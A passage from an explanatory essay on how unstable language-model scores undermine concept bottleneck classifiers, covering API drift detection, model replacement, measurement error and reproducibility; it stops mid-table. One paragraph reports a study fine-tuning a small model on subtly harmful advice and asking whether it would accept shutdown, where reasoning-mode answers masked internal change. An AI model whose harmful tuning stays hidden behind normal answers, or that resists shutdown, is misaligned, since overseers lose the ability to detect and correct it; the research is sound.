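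Some of the measured drift was only a change in formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put Markdown marks around the code. The essay objected to penalising the model for this. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed, while the March version's share stayed at 52%, so the programs had improved.

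Formatting changes can ruin a concept bottleneck. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. In their example, the June version put the answer in brackets but capitalized its first letter. Scoring software that looks for "high" and finds "High" might store a 0 for nearly every review, even if the model still rates the menus the same way.

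Other answers changed in substance. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the opinion questions in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed between the two versions. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so variation between runs can't explain most of the change. On a medical exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers changed but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed nearly all of the change.

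### Detecting a change from logprobs

Silent updates are harder to study, since the developer doesn't know when to look. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three occasions in 2025 when the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Checking for such changes with a benchmark is expensive, so they propose a much cheaper method that asks for a single token:

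1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times now and ten times at a later date.
3. Average each token's logprob over each set of requests. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob on that list.
4. Measure how far the averages have moved.
5. Check whether a shift of that size could be chance.

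The averaging is necessary because logprobs vary between identical calls even when the model stays the same. The measure in step 4 is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the average for "The" moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and the average for "I" from −1.20 to −1.05. Then S is (0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.10.

Step 5 is a permutation test. The software pools all 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.003, and the model or its serving system has probably changed.

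To measure how sensitive the test is, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on a few more conversations, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The AUROC, here the probability that an altered model gives a larger S than an unaltered one, averaged 0.915 for logprob tracking, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for a method that compares 50-token replies. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small update of the weights after one conversation. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less at each step, was harder to detect.

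At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint (one model at one provider) every hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

They then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which developers might expect to be the most stable. A hosting company can quantize an open model or replace the software that runs it at any time, so the model is only fixed for those who run it themselves.

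Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but small changes could have gone undetected. To avoid false alarms on live systems, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the average logprob moved by 1, which multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. Many of the small updates that the method caught in the laboratory would not have met these criteria.

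The 37 changes also lack outside confirmation. Two of the providers the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't.

### Detecting a change without logprobs

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that needs only the text of the reply. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

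Ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences. With two possible tokens, the softmax formula gives the first a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

where g is its lead over the other in raw score and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, an exact tie gives a probability of 0.50. If an update moves the gap by just 0.05, the probability jumps to 0.993. But if the first token had already led by 1, its probability would be almost exactly 1 both before and after the update, and nobody could see the difference. The near-ties that make concept scores fragile are therefore what makes this test sensitive.

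The method has three steps:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at a temperature of 0. Keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these five prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the new tokens with the record.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. If a prompt originally gave "A" and "B" half the time each and now gives "A" in all three new samples, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. One such result is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times with probability 1/4. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so the method averages the distance over several prompts.

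In tests on nine open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that used only the reply text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI clearly confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company announced there that it was redirecting requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A developer who didn't read the changelog could have kept collecting scores without knowing that they came from a different model.

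A silent change may also be accidental. The same study cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

With 2,000 prompts, the search for border inputs found at least one on only 76% of 131 endpoints without using the model's reasoning mode. On two others, the API hid the reasoning, so the first token was invisible. The method also needs a very low temperature. GPT-6 Astra offers neither logprobs nor a temperature setting, so neither of these tests works on it as designed.

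### Has the change affected the concept scores?

Both tests react to small changes anywhere in the system, but they don't measure how much those changes affect the scores. A small shift in the probabilities after "x" may not change any score, because a shift of that size only changes a written answer when the top options were almost equally likely.

A model's weights can change without a visible change in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. He then asked the model unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept being shut down. Readings of its internal activity moved steadily as the harmful share rose. Its answers also moved steadily with reasoning switched off, but with reasoning switched on they stayed the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached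 90%. The questions were about the model's own conduct, not about a text, but the results are a good reason to test a scorer with exactly the settings it uses in practice.

An undetected change could also affect the scores. For example, an update that makes the model write shorter explanations might alter a score that comes at the end of a long reply without changing the first token after "x". So a developer should rescore a fixed set of texts on a schedule and whenever a detector reports a change.

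The comparison needs a baseline like the repeat floor in the definition study, where Kaplan compares two samples from the same unchanged model. For a concept bottleneck, this means scoring the set twice at the start. Suppose the set has 200 reviews and 4 service scores (2%) differ between the first two runs. If 16 scores (8%) differ from the first run six months later, the increase of 6 percentage points is nearly three standard errors, and the scorer has probably changed. If 7 differ, it may only be noise. Even if none differ, up to about 1.5% of service scores on similar reviews might have changed, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of reviews.

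The developer should make this comparison separately for each concept. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although the scores for two of them clearly did. As with accuracy, counting the individual scores that changed is better than comparing averages.

Scores for mixed reviews will usually change first, for the same reason that border inputs work, but a test set containing only mixed reviews would exaggerate the effect on ordinary ones. The developer should include both kinds and report their results separately. The developer should also save the full replies, to distinguish changes in judgement from changes in formatting, such as capitalization.

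All of this is cheap with a small model. Scoring 200 reviews on ten concepts takes 2,000 calls. At 500 input tokens per call, that is a million input tokens, which would cost about ten cents at the GPT-6 Luna price given earlier.

### Can another model reproduce the scores?

When a provider retires the scorer, the developer has to find a replacement. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, set out a procedure for this in management research, where language models label texts such as business proposals and product reviews. They argue that researchers first have to control four sources of measurement error, or they can't tell whether a difference comes from the new model or from something else:

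| Source of error | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Inconsistent criteria for the labels | Refining the guidelines over several rounds raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Human baseline | Unreliable reference labels | Kappa was 0.1 to 0.4 higher among people who had helped develop the guidelines than among people who had only read them |
| Prompt | The way the prompt presents the guidelines | Putting them in the system prompt looked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant |
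| Model | Differences between language models | No model was best on all nine tasks |

Part of the gain from the refined guidelines arises because the human annotators also followed them when making the reference labels. The list omits variation between repeated runs, although every model ran at a temperature of 1. Some of the apparent differences between prompts and models may therefore be due to chance.

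Cheng and colleagues then test whether an open-weight model could stand in for a closed one. Both models label the same texts, and a logistic regression estimates

logit P(label matches the human reference) = α₀ + αₘ

where α₀ describes the closed model and αₘ is how much better or worse open model m does. If the 95% confidence interval for αₘ includes 0, they accept the open model as a backup. There were five tasks for which they had developed the guidelines themselves and a closed model did best. On all five, at least one open model passed.

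This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equivalent. Suppose that, out of 200 texts, only the closed model is right on 20 and only the open model is right on 10. The open model is 5 percentage points less accurate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 points better to 10.3 points worse. The interval includes 0, so the open model passes. To test for equivalence, researchers would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and check that the whole interval stays within that limit.

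One of the five tasks was to classify what customers wanted in conversations with a service department. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.43 with the human labels and the three open models had 0.19 to 0.25, but at least one of the open models still passed. This may be partly because the regression uses plain accuracy rather than kappa. Even so, few developers would consider the open models interchangeable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

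The test also compares accuracy rather than the labels themselves. Two models, like two wordings of a prompt, can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. A replacement for GPT-4-0613 could match its accuracy on menu variety and still score many reviews differently, and the prediction layer would keep using the weights it learned from the old scores.

After the shutdown, a developer who saved the texts, replies and scores can still run any later model on the same texts and compare the results. But they can't get the old model's score for a new review. They also can't tell how often GPT-4-0613 would have given different scores for the same request, unless someone ran the same requests twice while it was still available.

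## How do unstable scores change a bottleneck's explanations?

The effect of a changed score depends on whether the developer refits the prediction layer. If the layer is frozen, its weights stay the same, so only the prediction and explanation for that review change. If the developer refits the layer to the new scores, the weights change too, which can change the explanation of every review.

### Frozen weights

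In the restaurant example, the review that praised the lamb and the long menu scored +1 for food quality, 0 for service and +1 for menu variety. Here are the results of three possible scoring changes, with the weights left as they were:

| Scores | Logit | Probability | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 0.79 | Food +1.2, menu +0.6 |
| Menu variety falls from +1 to −1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Food +1.2, menu −0.6 |
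| Food quality falls from +1 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Menu +0.6 |
| Menu variety falls to 0, service rises to +1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Food +1.2, service +0.8 |

The classifier labels the review positive in all four cases, so a developer who checks only the label will miss all of these changes. The second and third rows even have the same probability, although the menu counts against the restaurant in one and is the only thing in its favour in the other.

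Small error rates add up across concepts. In the definition study, a harmless rewording typically changed between one in twenty and one in seven labels. If each of ten concept scores had a 5% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 40% of reviews would have at least one changed score.

### What refitting can absorb

Refitting fully corrects one kind of change. Suppose a new scale turns every score s into

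s′ = as + b

where a and b are the same for every review and a isn't 0. A layer with a weight of w on the old score makes exactly the same predictions with a weight of w/a on the new one, as long as the intercept falls by wb/a. For example, if menu variety moves from the scores −1, 0 and +1 to 1, 3 and 5, then a is 2 and b is 3. The weight goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and the intercept from −0.5 to −1.4, and every review keeps its old probability.

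The explanation can still look different. Menu variety contributes 0 to a review that doesn't mention the menu on the old scale, but 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 on the new one. Every review now gets a positive contribution, so the menu seems to help even when the review complains about it. Measuring each contribution relative to the average review, as w × (score − average score), gives the same answer on both scales.

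Regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting, also breaks the exact equivalence. It adds a penalty for large weights, often proportional to their squares. The squared menu weight falls from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.3² = 0.09, so the penalty shrinks menu variety less than before and the concept gains importance for no good reason. Standardizing each concept's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting prevents this.

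A linear layer can't correct for a change that stretches part of the scale. If a complaint, silence and praise score 1, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 3 and 5, the two steps are no longer equal. The step from complaint to silence is now three times the step from silence to praise, whatever the weight. The layer also can't correct for random error, because the error differs from one review to the next.

### How random error gives weight to the wrong concept

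Suppose that a reviewer's star rating depends on the food and not at all on the service, but that restaurants with good food also tend to have good service. Both concepts are standardized and their correlation is 0.6. The true weights are 1 for food and 0 for service. The scorer measures service perfectly, but its food score is

observed food = true food + e

where e is random error with a variance of 0.25. This is classical measurement error, which *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) uses to illustrate how the errors of a machine-learning model bias a later regression.

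Linear regression chooses weights that satisfy two equations, one for each concept:

Var(food) × w₁ + Cov(food, service) × w₂ = Cov(food, rating)

Cov(food, service) × w₁ + Var(service) × w₂ = Cov(service, rating)

Here "food" is the observed score. The error raises its variance from 1 to 1.25 but leaves the covariances alone, so with enough reviews the equations become

1.25 w₁ + 0.6 w₂ = 1

0.6 w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

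The second equation gives w₂ = 0.6 − 0.6w₁. Substituting this into the first gives 0.89w₁ = 0.64, so w₁ is 0.72 and w₂ is 0.17. Service gets a positive weight, although it has no effect on the rating, because its score gives the regression more information about how good the food really was.

An error variance of 0.25 isn't extreme. Two scorings of the same reviews with independent errors of that size would have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The result depends heavily on how closely the two concepts are related:

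| Correlation between food and service | Weight on food | Weight on service | Predictable variation in ratings still explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 89% |

The explanation gets worse as the concepts become more correlated, even though the predictions improve. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant concept has the larger weight. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the weights approach these values as the sample grows. A developer who refitted the layer on a new sample would get much the same wrong weights and might take this as a sign that they were reliable.

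### Why errors from prompts may be worse

The derivation assumes that the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true scores, the other concept and the rating. On a three-point scale, the error can't be unrelated to the true score, because any error on a review that deserves +1 makes its score too low. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also questions whether a language model's annotations behave like independent draws from one distribution across concepts and inputs. The derivation also assumes a linear regression, so the exact figures don't carry over to a logistic one.

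Errors caused by a prompt are often systematic. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked language models to pick out important genes from the same experimental data under different prompts. Two similar wordings led to different selections, even though each gave highly stable results when repeated. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may be legitimate. But for such a scorer, e stays much the same from call to call, so repeating the call won't reveal it.

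The most harmful errors are those that go along with the label. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a related case, in which a language model stands in for survey participants from two equally large political groups. The model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by

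Cov(group, error) / Var(group) = (δ/4) / (1/4) = δ

The same arithmetic applies if the two groups are positive and negative reviews. A scorer might rate service slightly too high in enthusiastic reviews that never mention the staff, and slightly too low in angry ones. The average service scores of the two groups would then differ by δ more than they should. The prediction layer would give service too much weight. Accuracy might rise, because the error is correlated with the label.

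*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that models' errors in annotating interview transcripts were associated with facts about the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. Regressions on those annotations gave some misleading results.

### Refitted weights in practice

*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, comes close to testing a refitted prediction layer. It had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, label 2019 financial news headlines as positive, negative or neutral for the company concerned. Each model received nine prompts, which varied the reply format, gave the model a role such as finance expert, or told it to think carefully. A separate regression for each of the 45 combinations of model and prompt then predicted the company's share returns from the labels.

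The headlines and returns were the same every time, but the weights on "positive" and "negative" varied in size and sometimes in sign. With some combinations, good news appeared to predict lower returns. Headlines explain little of the movement in share prices, so many of the true weights may be close to zero, where the sign of an estimate flips easily. A bottleneck with a few strong concepts should have steadier weights, but those on its minor concepts could still flip sign.

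*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such changes lead to a wrong conclusion. The study repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. It then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further right on the economy than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the most capable models and about half with the small ones, usually because the test missed a real difference.

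In 68.3% of cases where the human labels showed a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. This is a worst-case figure, because one bad combination among all those tested is enough for a case to count. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error, which suggests that no style of prompt is much safer than another, though a particular wording can still reverse a particular result. The risk was highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

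These regressions compared an annotation between groups of texts, whereas a prediction layer predicts the group from the annotation. The association has the same sign either way when there is one yes-or-no concept and two groups, but the sign can differ when there are several related concepts, because each concept's weight also depends on the errors in the other scores.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that two models will generally have different patterns of errors, so switching models changes which errors occur as well as how many. In the food and service example, if a new scorer were accurate on food but noisy on service, food would get its full weight of 1 and service a weight of 0. The explanation would change substantially even though the restaurants and reviewers had stayed the same.

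### Wrong concept labels in image classifiers

The most thorough study of noise inside concept bottlenecks uses images. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with the bird photographs described earlier (200 species and 112 attributes) and with a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, independently of all the others, and trained a network to predict the concepts. They also measured concept alignment, which is how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts. These are the results for the birds:

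| Labels flipped | Species correct | Concepts correct | Concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the network still got 85.4% of the concepts right, but the classifier could hardly identify any birds. About 23% of the concepts were "susceptible", meaning that their accuracy fell by more than the average. At the highest noise level, the network got these right only 39.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while it got the rest right 98.6% of the time.

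Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but note that noise may also obscure rare ones. If an attribute appears in 10% of photographs and 40% of its labels are flipped, 6% of photographs have a correct "yes" and 36% have a false one, so only one "yes" in seven is true. A text classifier could have the same problem with a concept such as menu variety, if few reviews mention it and the scorer often marks it as present in reviews that don't.

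For 189 of the 200 species, the five most heavily weighted concepts were all susceptible. The ranking of the top five concepts for Le Conte's sparrow stayed mostly the same with 20% noise, but with 40%, "grey back" lost nearly all its weight and irrelevant attributes gained a lot. Park and colleagues show the same pattern for one other species.

The collapse to 4% doesn't predict how far accuracy would fall on text. Guessing among 200 species is right only 0.5% of the time, so accuracy can drop much further than it can when reviews are either positive or negative. On the animals, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%, though 40% noise lowered it to 41.9%. These networks also learned from the noisy labels, unlike a language model that scores reviews.

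In their main experiments, Park and colleagues fitted the prediction layer to the noisy labels but then gave it the network's own concept predictions, and this mismatch caused part of the damage. When they fitted the layer to those predictions instead, accuracy with 40% noise rose from 41.9% to 70.1% on the animals, but only from 4.0% to 6.1% on the birds. Text bottlenecks normally fit the layer to the scorer's own output, which avoids the mismatch unless the scorer later changes and the layer isn't refitted.

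### Correcting a score by hand

Noise also makes it less useful to correct a wrong score by hand, because the corrected score still passes through weights that the layer learned from noisy scores. In the food and service example, raising the true food score by 1 should raise the predicted rating by 1, but with the fitted weights the rating rises by only 0.72. Changing the service score should have no effect, but each point changes the prediction by 0.17.

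Park and colleagues measured the effect by replacing every concept prediction for the birds with the correct value:

| Labels flipped in training | Species correct after correcting every concept |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

At the highest noise level, a user who corrected all 112 concepts would still get worse results than the clean model gave with no corrections. A few wrong edits by the user did little harm to the clean model, but the noisy models lost accuracy quickly.

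They tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, trains a network toward weights whose error barely rises when the weights shift slightly. With 20% noise, it raised accuracy on the birds from 50.4% to 54.2%. With no noise, it raised accuracy more, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it seems to improve the training of these networks in general rather than address bad labels specifically. It also has no direct use when the scorer is a language model that the developer doesn't train.

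The second remedy is easier to apply to language model scores. The software ranks the concepts by how uncertain the network is about them, and a person corrects the most uncertain first. With 20% noise and ordinary training, ten such corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random ones. With 40% noise, the same procedure raised it only from 4.0% to 10.7%. A developer could rank concept scores for review in the same way, using token probabilities or disagreement between repeated calls. But this wouldn't catch wrong scores that have low uncertainty.

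### Why accuracy can stay the same

Many different sets of weights can predict a label about equally well, especially when the concepts overlap. Statisticians call the collection of such models a Rashomon set. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as every model whose loss satisfies

loss ≤ reference loss + ε

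where the reference is a good model and ε is a small tolerance. The loss counts errors in both the label and the concepts. For example, one model might identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by the shape of its beak, with the same accuracy.

To find models that disagree, Feng and colleagues train several at once, rewarding accuracy and penalizing similar concept predictions for the same image. The method finds such models for image classifiers, so equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal explanations. This doesn't show that rewording a prompt would move a classifier from one of these models to another. They note that changing only the random seed usually produces models that rely on similar representations.

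Noise can harm a model's explanations much more than its label accuracy, even when nobody deliberately searches for such a model. Park and colleagues also trained the concept network and the prediction layer of some models together, which meant that training could lower concept accuracy to raise label accuracy. With 40% noise on the animals, label accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, but concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above guessing. With sharpness-aware minimization, the noisy model's label accuracy reached 86.6%, close to the clean model's 88.8%, but it got only 58.9% of its concepts right.

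A small test with ChatGPT suggests that systematic errors may be especially hard to spot from a classifier's accuracy. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each bird species has. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, but a classifier trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for human labels. (Agreement of 21.8% on yes-or-no questions would be far worse than guessing, so the figure probably measures the overlap between the attributes marked as present.) Because ChatGPT labelled whole species, its mistakes were the same for every photograph of a species. The classifier could therefore learn to identify a bird from wrong attributes, which can't correctly explain the identification.

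Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier using concept labels from an object detector. For each photograph, the detector looked only for concepts linked to the correct class. One version of the classifier treated the other concepts as absent, and another treated them as unknown. Their accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, were 81.9% and 81.4%.

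Shi and colleagues then removed the concepts that the detector hadn't looked for. This raised the first version's accuracy to 86.5% and lowered the second's to 80.9%. The removal changed 30.6% of the second version's predictions, although its average accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The test needs the correct class to decide what to remove, so it can only diagnose the classifier, not improve it. But it shows that two models with almost equal accuracy can use the same named concepts very differently.

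### Direct tests in text classifiers

Few studies have changed the prompt inside a text bottleneck and measured the effect. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) did so with a classifier for hate speech and replies that oppose it. Its concepts are adjectives such as "insulting" and "respectful". To score a text on each adjective, the classifier prompts Llama 3.1 8B for whether the adjective describes the text, then adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes". A small neural network then weights the adjectives and predicts the label.

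The tests used German posts from X, labelled as offensive or not, and YouTube comments, labelled as counter speech or not. The first test compared nine versions of the prompt, which gave the model either an expert role, such as linguist or content moderator, or no role. The average correlation between the scores from two versions was about 0.9 on both datasets, and the lowest was 0.71. The classifier's accuracy barely changed between versions.

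If the differences between roles were purely random, a correlation of 0.9 would correspond to an error variance of about 0.11. In the food and service example, the weights would then be 0.85 and 0.09 instead of 1 and 0. The effect on a single adjective could be larger, because the correlations seem to pool all the adjectives. If "insulting" scores higher than "respectful" under every prompt, that difference alone raises the pooled correlation.

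The second test added a definition of each adjective, written by GPT-4o. This had a much greater effect on the scores than on the results. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, with a maximum of 1:

| Dataset | Correlation between old and new scores | Macro-F1 without definitions | Macro-F1 with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German posts | 0.63 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| YouTube comments | 0.59 | 0.739 | 0.702 |

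On the German posts, the old scores account for only about 40% of the variation in the new ones (0.63²), yet macro-F1 fell by 0.003. Some of the change in scores may be an improvement, since a definition can correct a misunderstanding of the word. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues don't report whether the most important adjectives stayed the same, so the effect on the explanations is unknown. Their classifier isn't linear, and their language model is a small model from 2024.

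### When the list of concepts changes

When a language model also proposes the concepts, the list itself can vary from run to run. Shi and colleagues generated concepts five times for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another image dataset. They asked GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.7, three kinds of question about each class, such as which features are most important for recognizing it. After filtering, an average of 17.5 concepts per class remained.

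To compare two lists, they matched concepts with similar meanings and calculated

semantic Jaccard similarity = matched pairs / (matched pairs + unmatched concepts in both lists)

The overlap between lists averaged 0.48 over the ten pairs of runs. For two lists of the same length, about 65% of the concepts in each would have a match in the other. For the remaining third, a user would read different reasons even if the prompts and images were identical. Shi and colleagues did not record a random seed for their original lists, so they can't regenerate them exactly. The model is old, and a different matching threshold would give a different figure.

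The main concepts were steadier across Ludan and colleagues' five runs on restaurant reviews. But adding a concept such as "Overall Restaurant Quality" can still change the explanation completely, because it overlaps with all the others and can take much of their weight.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues replaced their whole list of adjectives, which social scientists had chosen, with 321 new ones that GPT-4o proposed. Only 23.8% of the original adjectives appeared in the new list, even counting synonyms as matches. Macro-F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.720 on the YouTube comments, even though GPT-4o had chosen the adjectives for that task, and from 0.781 to 0.778 on the German posts.

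The adjectives overlap so much that few of them are essential. Shuffling one adjective's scores among the texts typically changed macro-F1 by less than 0.005. The main exception was "insulting" on the German posts, where shuffling lowered macro-F1 by 0.037. This was the only adjective on which the predictions clearly depended, but it is so close to the label itself that it is one of the least informative reasons for calling a post offensive.

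## What makes concept scores and their explanations reproducible?

If a developer publishes the restaurant classifier, another researcher could check it in three ways. Recomputation means refitting the prediction layer to the stored table of scores. Rescoring means sending the same reviews through the same scorer to see whether it gives the same scores. Replication means using a different scorer, with its own prompt or model, to see whether it leads to the same explanation.

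| Aim | What stays the same | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Reviews, scores and fitting code | Publishing the table of scores |
| Rescoring | Reviews, prompts, model and settings | A model with fixed weights, deterministic serving, averages over repeated calls |
| Replication | Reviews and concept definitions | Averages over several prompts and models, a check against human labels |

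Recomputing the weights is the easiest kind of reproduction. Anyone with the table of scores can recover the weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, even after the provider has retired the model. But the recomputed weights would match exactly even if half the scores were wrong, and the table has no scores for new reviews.

Success at rescoring doesn't guarantee replication either, because a scorer can repeat the same mistakes every time.

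### Averaging over prompts and calls

Averaging helps with both rescoring and replication, but not in the same way. Suppose that one review's score from prompt p on call r is

y(p, r) = m + a(p) + e(p, r)

where m is the average score over all reasonable wordings, a(p) is the effect of this wording, and e(p, r) is the random variation between identical calls. If the wordings and calls vary independently, an average over P prompts with R calls each has

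variance = prompt variance / P + call variance / (P × R)

With a prompt variance of 0.04 and a call variance of 0.01, the results are:

| Prompts | Calls per prompt | Total calls | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.0405 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.0085 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |

Repeating one prompt 20 times hardly helps, because all 20 calls share the same wording. For a fixed number of calls, spreading them over more prompts always lowers the variance. This holds even when calls vary a lot, such as when the scorer writes "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% (a call variance of 0.24). In practice, the number of prompts is limited by how many wordings a developer can find that mean the same thing.

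Rescoring uses the same prompts both times, so their effects cancel and only the second term matters. That term is 0.0005 for every row with 20 calls. Twenty calls with one prompt are therefore as good as any other arrangement of 20 calls for getting the same scores back from the same system, but they do very little to keep scores from changing when another researcher words the prompt differently.

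A developer can estimate both variances from a pilot with several prompts and several calls each. The spread among calls with the same prompt gives the call variance. The spread among the prompts' averages still contains some call noise, so

prompt variance = variance of the prompt averages − call variance / R

If the averages of four calls have a variance of 0.0425 and the call variance is 0.01, the prompt variance is 0.0425 − 0.01/4 = 0.04. Five prompts give a poor estimate for a single review, so averaging the estimates over many reviews is better.

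*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging in QA-Emb, a system that describes a passage by a language model's answers to hundreds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the passage mentions a place. A linear regression then uses the answers to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. Averaging the answers over two models and two prompts gave a correlation of 0.116 between predicted and measured activity, compared with 0.105 to 0.114 for single versions. The gain was probably small because each prediction already combined the answers to many questions about many passages.

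### Errors that every prompt shares

Averaging can't remove an error that every prompt makes. If all the prompts score a review too high by b, the average squared error is

b² + prompt variance / P + call variance / (P × R)

With b at 0.3, five prompts and four calls give 0.09 + 0.0085 = 0.0985. With an unlimited number of prompts, the total would still be 0.09, because the average would be very stable but still 0.3 too high.

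Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models did worst at judging whether a text was about maths research, with accuracy close to chance. The texts that should have got a "no" came from other quantitative fields and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered "yes" for most of them. Five paraphrases of that question would probably all get wrong answers on the same texts.

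Adding models doesn't necessarily help. In the tutoring excerpts, a majority vote among three models didn't improve the diagnoses of students' errors. To find an error that the models share, a developer needs some human labels or a text whose correct score is obvious. If the scores are 0.3 too high on average in the labelled sample, the developer can revise the definition or correct the scores. But correcting every review's score by the same amount only works if the error is about the same size for all of them.

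### The variance-aware protocol

Camuffo and colleagues turned these ideas into a protocol for text annotation in January 2026. They proposed it because they found that small design choices can shift a model's answers by 12 to 85 percentage points. To measure the shifts, they gave language models the same two descriptions of a business model and asked which was better. They made 20 calls for each version of the question, at temperature 1, and compared the average probability of choosing the first description.

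| Change to the prompt | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "More likely to succeed" to "a better idea" | 0.3 |
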